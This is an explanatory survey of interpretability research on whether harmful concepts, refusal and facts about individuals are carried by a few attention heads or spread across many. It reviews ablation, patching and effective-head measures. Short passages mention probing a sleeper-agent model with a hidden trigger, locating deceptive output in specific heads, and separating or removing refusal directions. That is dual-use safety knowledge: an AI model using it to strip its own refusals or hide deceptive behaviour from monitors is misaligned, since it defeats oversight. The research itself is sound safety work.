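# How Widely Harmful Concepts Are Spread Across Attention Heads in Language Models

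## Attention heads, concepts and how spread is measured

An attention head is one of many small units that work in parallel inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. Heads copy information from earlier points in a text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have studied individual heads for several years, and some of that work is now relevant to safety. Developers would like to remove knowledge about biological weapons from a model, or stop it from deceiving users or reproducing facts about private individuals. Whether they can do so without damaging the model's other abilities depends partly on spread, meaning how many components share an effect and how evenly they share it.

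If only five heads carried a harmful concept, an engineer could switch them off and leave the rest of the model alone, but switching off several hundred would probably damage much else. There are three competing views of how heads relate to concepts. The first is that a few heads carry a concept. The second is that heads only move knowledge stored in other parts of the network. The third is that the single head is the wrong unit to count, because heads share functions.

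Weapons knowledge, deception and facts about specific people are useful test cases because they are very different from one another. Weapons knowledge is a large body of facts and procedures. Deception has no fixed content, since a model can deceive about a used car or a hand of cards. Facts about one person are narrow and concrete.

### The transformer layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long list of numbers (a vector) for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token alone, and every layer adds to it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the update at layer $l$ as

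$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, one of the layer's $H$ heads, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the layer's other main part. After the last layer, the stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP in the network. The model converts this sum into a score for each possible next token.

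The equation does not fully show how much each term contributes to the sum, because later heads and MLPs take the running total as their input. Removing a head in layer 5, for example, can also change the outputs of layers 6 onwards. The equation also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats as roughly a fixed multiplier for any given input.

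An attention head copies a weighted mix of information from the positions it can draw on. To compute the weights, it multiplies the residual stream by two learned matrices, producing a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on. The more closely a key matches the query, the larger that position's weight, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to one. A third matrix produces a value vector for each position, which holds the information to copy. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, and a fourth matrix maps the result back into the residual stream.

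An MLP processes the vector at each position separately, without access to other positions. It expands the vector into a much wider layer of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, heads primarily route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a hypothetical example of this division of labour in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the score for "Prize". The neuron stores the association with the prize, but it needs the head to supply its input. Someone who wanted to remove this fact could therefore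 target either component.

Real models have far more heads. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers of 8 heads, or 208 in all. Llama-2-7B, from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Ten heads make up about 5% of Gemma-2-2B's total and 1% of Llama-2-7B's, so any claim about "a few heads" is hard to interpret without the model's total.

### Four meanings of a harmful concept

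People use "harmful concept" for four different things. For example, when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a model may have the relevant chemistry in its weights (hazardous knowledge) and may be able to write steps that a reader could follow (harmful-answer generation). It may also register internally that the request is dangerous (recognition of harm), and it may decline to answer (refusal).

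Safety teams want to remove a model's hazardous knowledge and its ability to generate harmful answers, while keeping its ability to recognize harm and refuse harmful requests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that content moderation and policy enforcement need models that understand harm without being able to produce it.

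That goal makes sense only if models represent the four separately, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they do. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tied refusal to one direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction to the model's activity made the model refuse harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* later found a different direction for harmfulness, which challenged the common assumption that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness.

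A LessWrong post with the same title, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describes the key test. The researchers take a harmless request, append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and have the model answer "No" or "Certainly". The two directions have different effects: adding the harmfulness direction flips the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". The test does not clearly show that refusal steering leaves the model's judgement of the request unchanged, because the refusal direction promotes tokens like "No". In the comments, the researchers agree that this direction mostly controls the output of refusal tokens, which may be shallower than a decision to decline.

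Harmfulness and refusal are similarly separate in other models. Separation is usually measured by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found cosines of 0.10 or less at every layer. The harm signal peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. Low cosines rule out that harmfulness and refusal are the same direction, but on their own they are otherwise fairly weak evidence, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

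Generating harmful content is also separable from recognising, refusing and explaining it. Orgad and colleagues set to zero the parameters that most supported harmful answers, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's total. Harmful answers fell sharply, yet the models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger. Further training on harmful examples brought much of the ability back, so most of the underlying knowledge had probably survived. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) report that early layers detect harmfulness in a prompt, while late layers, mainly their MLPs, produce the harmful text. A claim to have located "harm" in a model could refer to any of these abilities.

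### Finding a direction for a concept

A concept vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for a concept. The simplest recipe is a difference of means. Researchers collect a set $D_+$ of prompts that involve the concept and a set $D_-$ of prompts that do not, average the residual stream over each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} r_l(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} r_l(p)$$

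What the vector represents depends on the two sets. If $D_+$ holds harmful requests and $D_-$ harmless ones, the vector will tend to mix recognition of harm with refusal, because a well-trained model does both on $D_+$ and neither on $D_-$. The vector may not contain any weapons knowledge. An engineer who used it to choose which heads to remove could therefore remove the recognition and refusal that the safety team wants to keep.

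The result also depends on which token is measured. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, activity at the last token of the user's instruction clusters by whether the request is harmful, while activity at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, clusters by whether the model will refuse.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without comparing two sets of examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers name each direction after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The names in one collection for Gemma-2-2B include "dog", "San Francisco" and "French". These names are people's interpretations of examples, so a direction may cover more or less than its name suggests.

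Su and colleagues score every head by the average cosine between its output and a concept vector, and take the $K$ highest-scoring heads as the head set for that concept. Scoring requires only one run of the model per prompt. But the cosine does not reflect the size of a head's output or whether later layers use that output, so Su and colleagues also rescale the chosen heads and observe how the model's text changes.

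Probing has a similar limit. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it, because activations can include results of earlier processing that no later step uses. A flexible probe can also score well by fitting noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

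This gap between reading and use matters little for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99% (chance is 50%), which is good enough for an alarm. But the gap matters a great deal for removal, because deleting information that the model never used won't change its behaviour.

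### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers test whether a model uses a component by changing the component and observing the effect on the model's output. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero or with its average over many texts. If the behaviour being studied then fails, the component was necessary for it under those conditions. Ablation is imprecise because a head's output may carry a sentence's language, topic and grammar together, and ablation removes all three.

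Patching is more selective. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so components that track only these shared features show no effect. The result applies to the contrast between these two prompts and may not extend to others.

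Researchers can patch in two directions. In noising, they insert a component's activity from an altered prompt into a normal run and check whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. In denoising, they insert its activity from the normal prompt into the altered run and check whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient.

In the Nobel example, noising and denoising can give very different results. If the altered prompts are random words, noising picks out the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because the neuron's normal output already includes the head's effect. The head is necessary but not sufficient, since restoring it alone leaves "Peace" missing.

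Calling a set of heads "sufficient" is also a limited claim, because the rest of the network is still running. The parameters that Orgad and colleagues identified were necessary for harmful answers, but a model that kept only those parameters would stop working. Barez and colleagues measure both properties as fractions of the model's normal score on a behaviour. Necessity is the fraction lost after removing a set of heads, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains after removing everything outside the set. They also measure specificity, the share of the total effect that falls on the target behaviour rather than on others, which matters most for someone planning a removal. Small sets that are both necessary and sufficient are rare. By the survey's estimate, a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

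Patching heads one at a time takes one run per head, or 1,024 runs for a single pair of prompts in Llama-2-7B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$e_h \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_h} \cdot \left(a_h^{\text{clean}} - a_h^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

$M$ is the output score of interest, $a_h$ is the head's output, and the derivative is the rate at which $M$ responds to small changes in that output. This linear approximation works well for shortlisting heads, but it can be wrong where effects level off or heads interact, so the shortlisted heads still need to be tested with actual patching.

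Researchers can also patch a single direction inside a component, but this can change the model's behaviour as intended even when the model does not normally compute the concept that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that the patched direction may be a blend of two unrelated directions, one that tracks the concept but has no effect downstream and another that affects the output.

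### Two measures of spread

One measure of spread is the size of the smallest set of heads that produces a chosen effect. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied this measure to deception by ranking heads with attribution patching and finding the fewest top-ranked heads that, when patched, at least halved the probability of a deceptive sentence. In four reasoning models this took 8, 32, 64 and 128 heads, between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's total. As a control, they patched random sets of the same size, which typically cut the probability by less than 15%. Without such a control, a large set proves little, because patching any 128 heads may disrupt a model.

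All four counts are powers of two, which suggests that the search doubled the number of heads at each step and that the true minimum could be little more than half the reported count. Ranking heads by individual effect can also miss a smaller set that works well together. The count depends on the threshold too. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking in terms of a trade-off curve between the number of components and how much of the behaviour they recover. They consider recovering 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

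The other measure needs no threshold. Write $e_h$ for the effect of head $h$. The effective number of heads is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h e_h\right)^2}{\sum_h e_h^2}$$

Ecologists use the same formula to count species in a habitat where a few are common and most are rare. If $n$ heads have equal effects and the rest have none, the formula gives $n$.

In a hypothetical model, the effects of 100 heads simply add up. If five heads each account for 18% of the total effect and the other 95 share the remaining 10% equally, the squares of the shares sum to 5 × 0.0324 from the strong heads plus about 0.0001 from the weak ones, or 0.1621. The effective number of heads is 1 divided by that sum, or about 6.2. If every head instead contributes 1%, the effective number is 100.

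| Measure | Five strong heads | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Heads needed for 50% of the effect | 3 | 50 |
| Heads needed for 90% | 5 | 90 |
| Heads needed for 95% | 53 | 95 |
| Effective number of heads | 6.2 | 100 |

As the 95% row shows, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% increases the number of heads counted from five to 53, because the last few per cent come from many heads that each contribute very little. These heads barely change the effective number, which makes it a steadier summary but a poor guide for anyone who needs to remove the last 5% as well.

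Errors in the measured effects of individual heads carry over to both measures. Some heads work against a behaviour, so ablating them improves it. With one head at +1 and another at −0.9, the formula gives 0.006 heads, which is meaningless, so researchers have to take absolute values or treat the opposing heads separately. The choice of output score also matters. Accuracy changes only when the model switches from one answer to another, so the whole effect can be attributed to whichever head happens to trigger the switch. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for a right and a wrong answer, because it changes smoothly and captures partial effects.

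### How redundancy misleads

If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating only one of them leaves the behaviour intact. Both measured effects are therefore zero, even though ablating both heads removes the behaviour. If the only other head involved has a small effect of 5%, the effective number is exactly 1, which reflects only that third head and misses A and B. Attribution patching around the normal run can fail in the same way, because the output hardly responds to small changes in A while B is active.

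Real models contain a partial version of this arrangement in backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement from the 2023 paper *The Hydra Effect*, in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost component's contribution. If each of the five strong heads in the example above had a backup of that strength, the measured effect of ablating each one would fall from 18% to 5.4%. The effective number would rise from 6.2 to 9.3, even though the same five heads would still produce most of the effect in the intact model.

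Testing every combination of heads would solve this problem, but Llama-2-7B has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million triples. Denoising is a partial solution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that it can identify components that are sufficient for a behaviour even when redundancy makes them unnecessary. Restoring either A or B alone brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds both. However, when a behaviour needs two heads in the same layer together, restoring one of them does nothing, so denoising misses them and only noising or ablation will find them.

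## The case that a few heads carry a concept

Su and colleagues avoid the problem of redundant heads by measuring what each head writes into the residual stream instead of what goes wrong when the head fails. Two redundant heads that write "French" therefore both get high scores. The method works for any concept that a researcher can turn into a vector. They applied it to concepts as different as "dog" and step-by-step reasoning, in language models and in an image classifier, and each time changed the model's behaviour by adjusting three to ten heads.

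### From a concept to a set of heads

The method starts with a concept vector $v_c$, which can come from several sources. Su and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder directions for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French" in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. For reasoning, they had no obvious set of contrasting prompts, so they averaged the model's activity over 100 grade-school maths questions without subtracting a baseline. For the image classifier, they used the row of the final matrix that produces the score for a label such as "tabby cat".

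Next they collect examples that involve the concept. For the four autoencoder concepts they kept only prompts that activated the direction at more than 80% of its maximum strength, which left roughly 100 prompts each. Each head's score is the average cosine between its output $a_{l,h}(p)$ on example $p$ and the concept vector:

$$S_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} \cos\big(a_{l,h}(p),\, v_c\big)$$

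The $K$ highest-scoring heads form the head set $M$. Su and colleagues set $K$ to 3 for image labels, 5 for reasoning and for the four autoencoder concepts, and 10 for safety, by which they mean refusing harmful requests. Five heads are 2.4% of the 208 in Gemma-2-2B.

To test a head set, they multiply the outputs of its heads by a single number $s$ and leave the rest of the layer alone:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{l,h} + s\sum_{h \in M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

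With $s = 1$ the model is unchanged, and with $s = 0$ the heads contribute nothing. A larger $s$ amplifies their contribution, while a negative $s$ makes them subtract what they would normally add. Multiplying part of each head's output matrix by $s$ has the same effect, so the intervention needs no training and changes only about 0.1% of the model's weights.

### What happened when they adjusted the heads

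"French" gave the clearest result, because software can count how many answers are in French. On 3,188 French reading-comprehension questions, the model originally gave 85.35% of its answers in French. After Su and colleagues reversed the sign of the five "French" heads, the figure fell to 1.66%. They compared this with steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream. Steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature lowered the figure to 3.98% at best, after a search over many strengths.

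That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because sparse-autoencoder features had performed poorly as steering tools. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that simple baselines outperformed them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought their performance close to that of a light form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to select and label them. A better-chosen feature might therefore have closed the 2.3-percentage-point gap. The fall from 85% to under 2% is stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on the comparison.

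The evidence for the other three autoencoder concepts consists only of sample conversations. With the "dog" heads reversed, the model named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. With the "yelling" heads reversed, it responded to an invitation to yell by recommending a more constructive approach. Strong amplification made the model repeat itself. When asked for five cities in California, it listed San Francisco over and over. One prompt per concept isn't enough to show how reliably the heads control that concept.

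To test reasoning, Su and colleagues amplified the heads and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 84.61% to 85.44% and Gemma-7B from 54.36% to 56.71%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gains amount to about 11 and 31 extra correct answers. The sampling error on a single score is about 1 point for the Llama model and 1.4 points for Gemma-7B, which makes the first gain hard to distinguish from noise. There is also some contamination, because the concept vector was built from 100 GSM8K test questions, although without their answers. An average over maths questions may also represent "this is a maths problem" more than reasoning. Scores on common-sense and coding tests moved by at most 1.8 points, so the amplification did little damage there.

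Other work suggests that reasoning heads don't have one consistent effect. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) took heads that had emerged early in reinforcement learning on GSM8K and amplified them by 30% in the original model. The score on MATH, a harder set of problems, rose from 56 to 60, but scores on two sets of competition problems fell. If these heads carried "reasoning" in general, amplifying them should have raised all three scores.

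The image classifier gave the most selective result. Reversing three heads reduced accuracy on the target label to zero, while accuracy on the other labels mostly held up. Su and colleagues suspect that labels for similar objects lost the most accuracy. However, this test favours the method because the concept vector for a label is the row that the model uses to compute that label's score. A head whose output points along that row raises the score almost by definition. Reversing the head lowers the score, so the classifier outputs another label, even if its earlier layers still distinguish a tabby cat from a tiger shark.

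### Head sets before and after post-training

Su and colleagues found almost the same heads in Gemma-2-2B before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across the four autoencoder concepts, 19 of the 20 selected heads matched, and the one change was in "yelling". They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns nearly all its knowledge before post-training. If the heads stay the same, safety teams could also locate a concept once and reuse the result after post-training.

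Independent evidence supports this well for facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched activity from true statements into false ones, such as a sentence that places Seattle in France. They mapped the layers and word positions where this changed the model's judgment of whether the statement was true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The maps cover whole layers, so they can't show whether individual heads stayed the same.

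Not everything a model learns is this stable. Du and colleagues found that the direction for refusal differed between the original and post-trained models, while the direction for truthfulness barely changed. In a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoner, Park and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the original heads in the relevant circuits remained active and many new ones had joined. A model learns "dog" and "French" from ordinary text, but anyone who locates a behaviour that post-training creates or reshapes will probably have to locate it again after each round of training.

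### Evidence from other methods

Su and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen heads, so part of each effect may come from disturbing any five heads. Two other groups ran such controls and also found small sets of heads that carry a concept.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used patching to study how models translate. They gave a model a prompt whose example translations were in a mixture of languages, so the prompt no longer indicated which language to use. They replaced one head's output with its average from normal prompts and checked whether the correct next word became more likely. Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out, and they were largely the same across 20 translation directions. A second test used example translations unrelated to their source sentences and picked out a mostly different group of heads that help preserve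 meaning.

When Lasnier and colleagues set the outputs of 1% of the language heads in Gemma-3-12B to zero, the model could no longer write in the requested language and switched between several languages within a sentence. Removing random heads did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence that the heads are necessary than Su and colleagues provide, because Lasnier and colleagues removed heads rather than reversing them. But when the requested language was English, the model kept writing English even without the language heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that English is the default and that the language heads override it. The "French" heads in Gemma-2-2B may likewise act as a switch that moves the model off its default language. A few heads could easily hold such a switch even if the vocabulary and grammar of French were spread through the whole network.

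Basile, Maiorca and colleagues came closer to testing a topic in *Head Pursuit* (2025). They looked for the heads in Mistral-7B that produce country names. For each head, their method selects from the vocabulary directions for those names one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the part of the head's output, across many questions, that earlier choices left unexplained. It then ranks the heads by how well the chosen directions explain their outputs. Reversing the outputs of the top 8 of the model's 1,024 heads noticeably reduced its score on trivia questions with a country as the answer. Scores on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers made no significant difference.

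Basile and colleagues also applied the method to toxic language, which is closer to what safety teams care about. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic outputs by 34% on one set of prompts and by 51% on another. Reversing random heads instead raised the number by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second. They selected the 32 heads using a list of offensive words, so the result mainly concerns the model's word choice, and a model can describe something dangerous in polite language.

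A small set of heads can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, ablated the ten heads that most favoured correct translations in each of two 8-billion-parameter models. Translation quality fell about twice as far as when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The ablation also damaged the models' ability to tell right from wrong answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, again more than ablating random heads did. Grammar judgements suffered less. Lasnier and colleagues measured only translation, so their heads might be just as widely used. This is a serious problem for removal, because an engineer who deleted ten "translation heads" would also delete some of the model's ability to answer questions.

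### Heads that the cosine score misses

Su and colleagues chose $K$ by checking heatmaps and sorted plots for the point where the top few scores separated from the rest. A top-$K$ rule returns $K$ heads for any vector, even a meaningless one. The residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so cosines between random vectors would typically be around 0.02 in size, and the largest of 208 would be about 0.06. The top scores therefore matter only if they are clearly higher than the rest. For the four autoencoder concepts, Su and colleagues report a sharp gap after the fifth head.

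The remaining heads can matter even when there is a sharp gap in scores. Suppose every head writes an output of length 1, five heads have a cosine of 0.3 with the concept, and another 45 have a cosine of 0.1. The five stand out on a heatmap, but together they add 1.5 units along the concept direction, while the other 45 add 4.5. Merrill and Srivastava's study of deception handled this better by increasing the number of heads until the behaviour had changed by a fixed amount. The values 3, 5 and 10 are not based on a common standard of that kind, so they are a poor guide to which concepts are more spread out.

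Another weakness is that the score uses only examples that contain the concept. A head that wrote roughly the same vector on every text would score highly for any concept that pointed in a similar direction. A simple check would be to subtract each head's average score on unrelated text.

The score also covers only what a head writes directly. For example, a head in layer 5 might detect that a question is in French and write a signal that a head in layer 20 reads before writing "answer in French". The behaviour depends on both heads, but while the second has a high cosine with "French", the first may have a cosine near zero because only the second head has to be able to read its signal.

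*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) separated heads' direct effects on the output from their effects through later heads. It studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It used path patching, which changes a head's output only along routes that bypass later heads. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on the model's choice of name, and some of these made the right answer less likely. Cosine similarity is well suited to finding heads that write the name, but it would probably miss a head that only influences where those final heads attend.

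Direct measurements can also exaggerate a head's importance because they ignore how other components can compensate for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that Pythia-1B, a small research model, partly compensates for the loss of many heads, even in the last layer, which has no attention heads or MLPs after it.

Basile and colleagues in effect tested the cosine approach. As a baseline, they ranked heads by how strongly their outputs pointed towards country names, using a version of the logit lens, a technique that reads intermediate activity as if it were the model's final output. Su and colleagues say the logit lens inspired their own score. Reversing the heads selected this way hurt performance on country questions and all other questions equally, so the heads mattered to the model but weren't specific to countries. The two scores differ in detail, so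 this doesn't refute Su and colleagues, but it suggests that ranking heads by simple alignment with a concept tends to pick out generally important heads.

### Suppressing a concept and removing it

Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. Suppose five heads provide 40% of a model's push towards French and many others provide the remaining 60%. Removing the five leaves 60% of the push. Reversing them leaves only 20%, because they now cancel much of the others' contribution, and that may be too little to overcome the English default. The fall to 1.66% therefore shows that five heads are enough to control the output language, but it doesn't show that they carry the concept, since most of the push towards French could still come from outside the five.

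The "French" example also suggests that knowledge survives the intervention. Su and colleagues asked the model, in French, what the current language was. With the heads reversed, it answered in English that the language of the prompt was English. It answered the question incorrectly, but it did answer it, so it could evidently still understand French. Reversing the heads a second time would restore the original model exactly. This kind of suppression is good enough for a developer who wants a chatbot to stay in English. It would be much less reassuring if the suppressed ability were writing a synthesis route for a nerve agent, since the model would still contain the relevant chemistry knowledge.

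Suppression can also affect more than the intended concept. With the "San Francisco" heads reversed, the model's list of five Californian cities became New York City, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. Only Los Angeles is in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder direction also includes some related geography. Another possibility is that the direction is fairly precise but the heads also have other functions. In either case, the result suggests that it may be hard to remove facts about one person without also removing facts about their colleagues and relatives.

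None of the concepts Su and colleagues tested was a body of hazardous knowledge. "Dog" and "yelling" are single words, "French" is a choice of output language, and the image labels are categories in a fixed list. Knowledge about biological weapons is far broader and overlaps with ordinary biology, and there may be no single vector that represents all of it.

Of the behaviors these experiments studied, refusal is the most closely related to safety. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and a study by Su and colleagues a year later both found that refusal depended on a small number of heads in some open chat models, although Zhou and colleagues also found that the same head could look essential under one kind of ablation and minor under another. But refusal is a behavior that safety teams want to keep, and a model can refuse every question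 about a pathogen in much the same words regardless of how much information about the pathogen it contains or where that information is stored.

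## The case that heads move knowledge stored elsewhere, tested on specific people

Gemma-2-2B could still understand French with its "French" heads reversed. This fits the second view of attention heads, in which MLPs store facts and heads move them to the position where the model produces its answer and combine them there.

A component stores a fact if the fact depends on the component's own weights, and moves a fact if it passes on what another component has written. A head that copies "Paris" from one position to another would copy "Rome" just as well, so its weights don't store any geographical knowledge. A head whose weights turn a vector for France into a vector for Paris does store such knowledge. Both heads write "Paris" into the residual stream, so both would score highly on the cosine measure that Su and colleagues used, and ablating either could stop the model from answering. But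 deleting the copying head would leave the fact in the model's weights, and another head might still retrieve it.

### From causal tracing to added-up facts

Much of the evidence for this view goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising in which the altered run adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

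Restoring MLP activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of blocking MLPs and blocking attention differed most in layers 3 to 10.

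In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model retrieves a stored fact. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject's name across several neighbouring middle or upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also found that early MLPs add related information at the subject's position before the model has processed which attribute the question is about. After GPT-2 XL processed "Iron Man", for example, words like "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" were near the top of its internal ranking at that position. Heads in the upper layers then extracted the relevant attribute in about 70% of the predictions the researchers examined.

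However, the same study found that these heads often had mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so they partly stored the knowledge themselves. The transformer's design allows this. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial set of facts if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights, with the number needed roughly proportional to the number of facts. Finding where a real model keeps its facts therefore requires testing it, and the answer may depend on how its developers sized and trained it.

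A single fact can also come from several places. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They converted each component's output into scores for the next word, and split each head's scores by the words it attended to. Some heads attended to the subject and raised the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to "country" and raised the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads did both, and MLPs at the last token also raised countries in general. "Italy" got the highest score because it was the one word that all of them raised.

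Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 point if the number is even, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither part can identify them alone.

At least in these examples, heads specialise by type of fact rather than by person, which makes it hard to remove facts about one person by deleting heads. One head in Pythia-2.8b extracted "basketball" for basketball players but didn't extract other sports. Heads of this kind responded even to irrelevant questions, so a prompt about Michael Jordan's country still boosted "basketball". Deleting such a head would weaken one kind of fact about every basketball player but leave Jordan's birthplace and career untouched.

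### Where a model keeps people it has just learned about

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested the division between MLPs and attention on facts about individual people. Their main model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, accepts both images and text. A vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, a small network called the projector converts those vectors into the format of word tokens, and a language model processes them along with the question. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the model on MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented people, each with a photograph and facts such as a home city and an occupation. The original model had never encountered these people, so anything it knew about them after fine-tuning had to come from the weights that fine-tuning changed.

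They began with causal tracing, but they swapped the person instead of adding noise. For the question "Where does this person live?" they replaced the photograph with someone else's, and for questions that gave a name they replaced the name. Then they restored one component's original activity and measured its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = S_{\text{restored}} - S_{\text{swapped}}$$

$S$ is the log-probability of the complete correct answer. MLP effects peaked at the name itself in layers 0 to 5 for names, and over the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for faces. Ko and colleagues think this is because the model can recognise a name from its surface form but has to combine many image tokens before it can recognise a face. Attention had its largest effect at the last token, in the middle to late layers, as expected if it retrieves knowledge stored elsewhere.

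Tracing shows which layers the model uses, but a layer may matter only because it passes on something from earlier. To test for storage, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one, which knew nothing about these people. They copied either the MLP weights or the attention weights, from layer 0 up to some layer $N$, and measured the gain in the answer score:

$$\Delta(m, N) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{\text{transplanted}(m,N)} - S_{\text{original}}\right]$$

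Here $m$ is the type of component, and the average is over questions about the people the model should later forget. Transplanting only the MLP weights produced about 79% of the gain from transplanting both types, while transplanting only the attention weights produced 58%. For MLPs, the gain per layer was highest in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the band of layers that tracing found for faces.

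The two percentages add up to 137%, so MLPs and attention must partly duplicate each other. Adding the attention weights after the MLP weights contributes only the last 21%, while adding the MLP weights after the attention weights contributes 42%. Attention's share is therefore 21% or 58%, depending on the order, and averages about 40%. MLPs hold more than attention by each of these measures, but the difference is much smaller than "MLPs store, heads move" implies.

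Some of attention's 58% may reflect the style of the answers rather than knowledge about people. Fine-tuning taught the model both the facts and the phrasing, as in "The person currently resides in Munich, Germany". The score covers every word of the answer, so weights that restored only the phrasing would raise it even if the model still couldn't name the right city.

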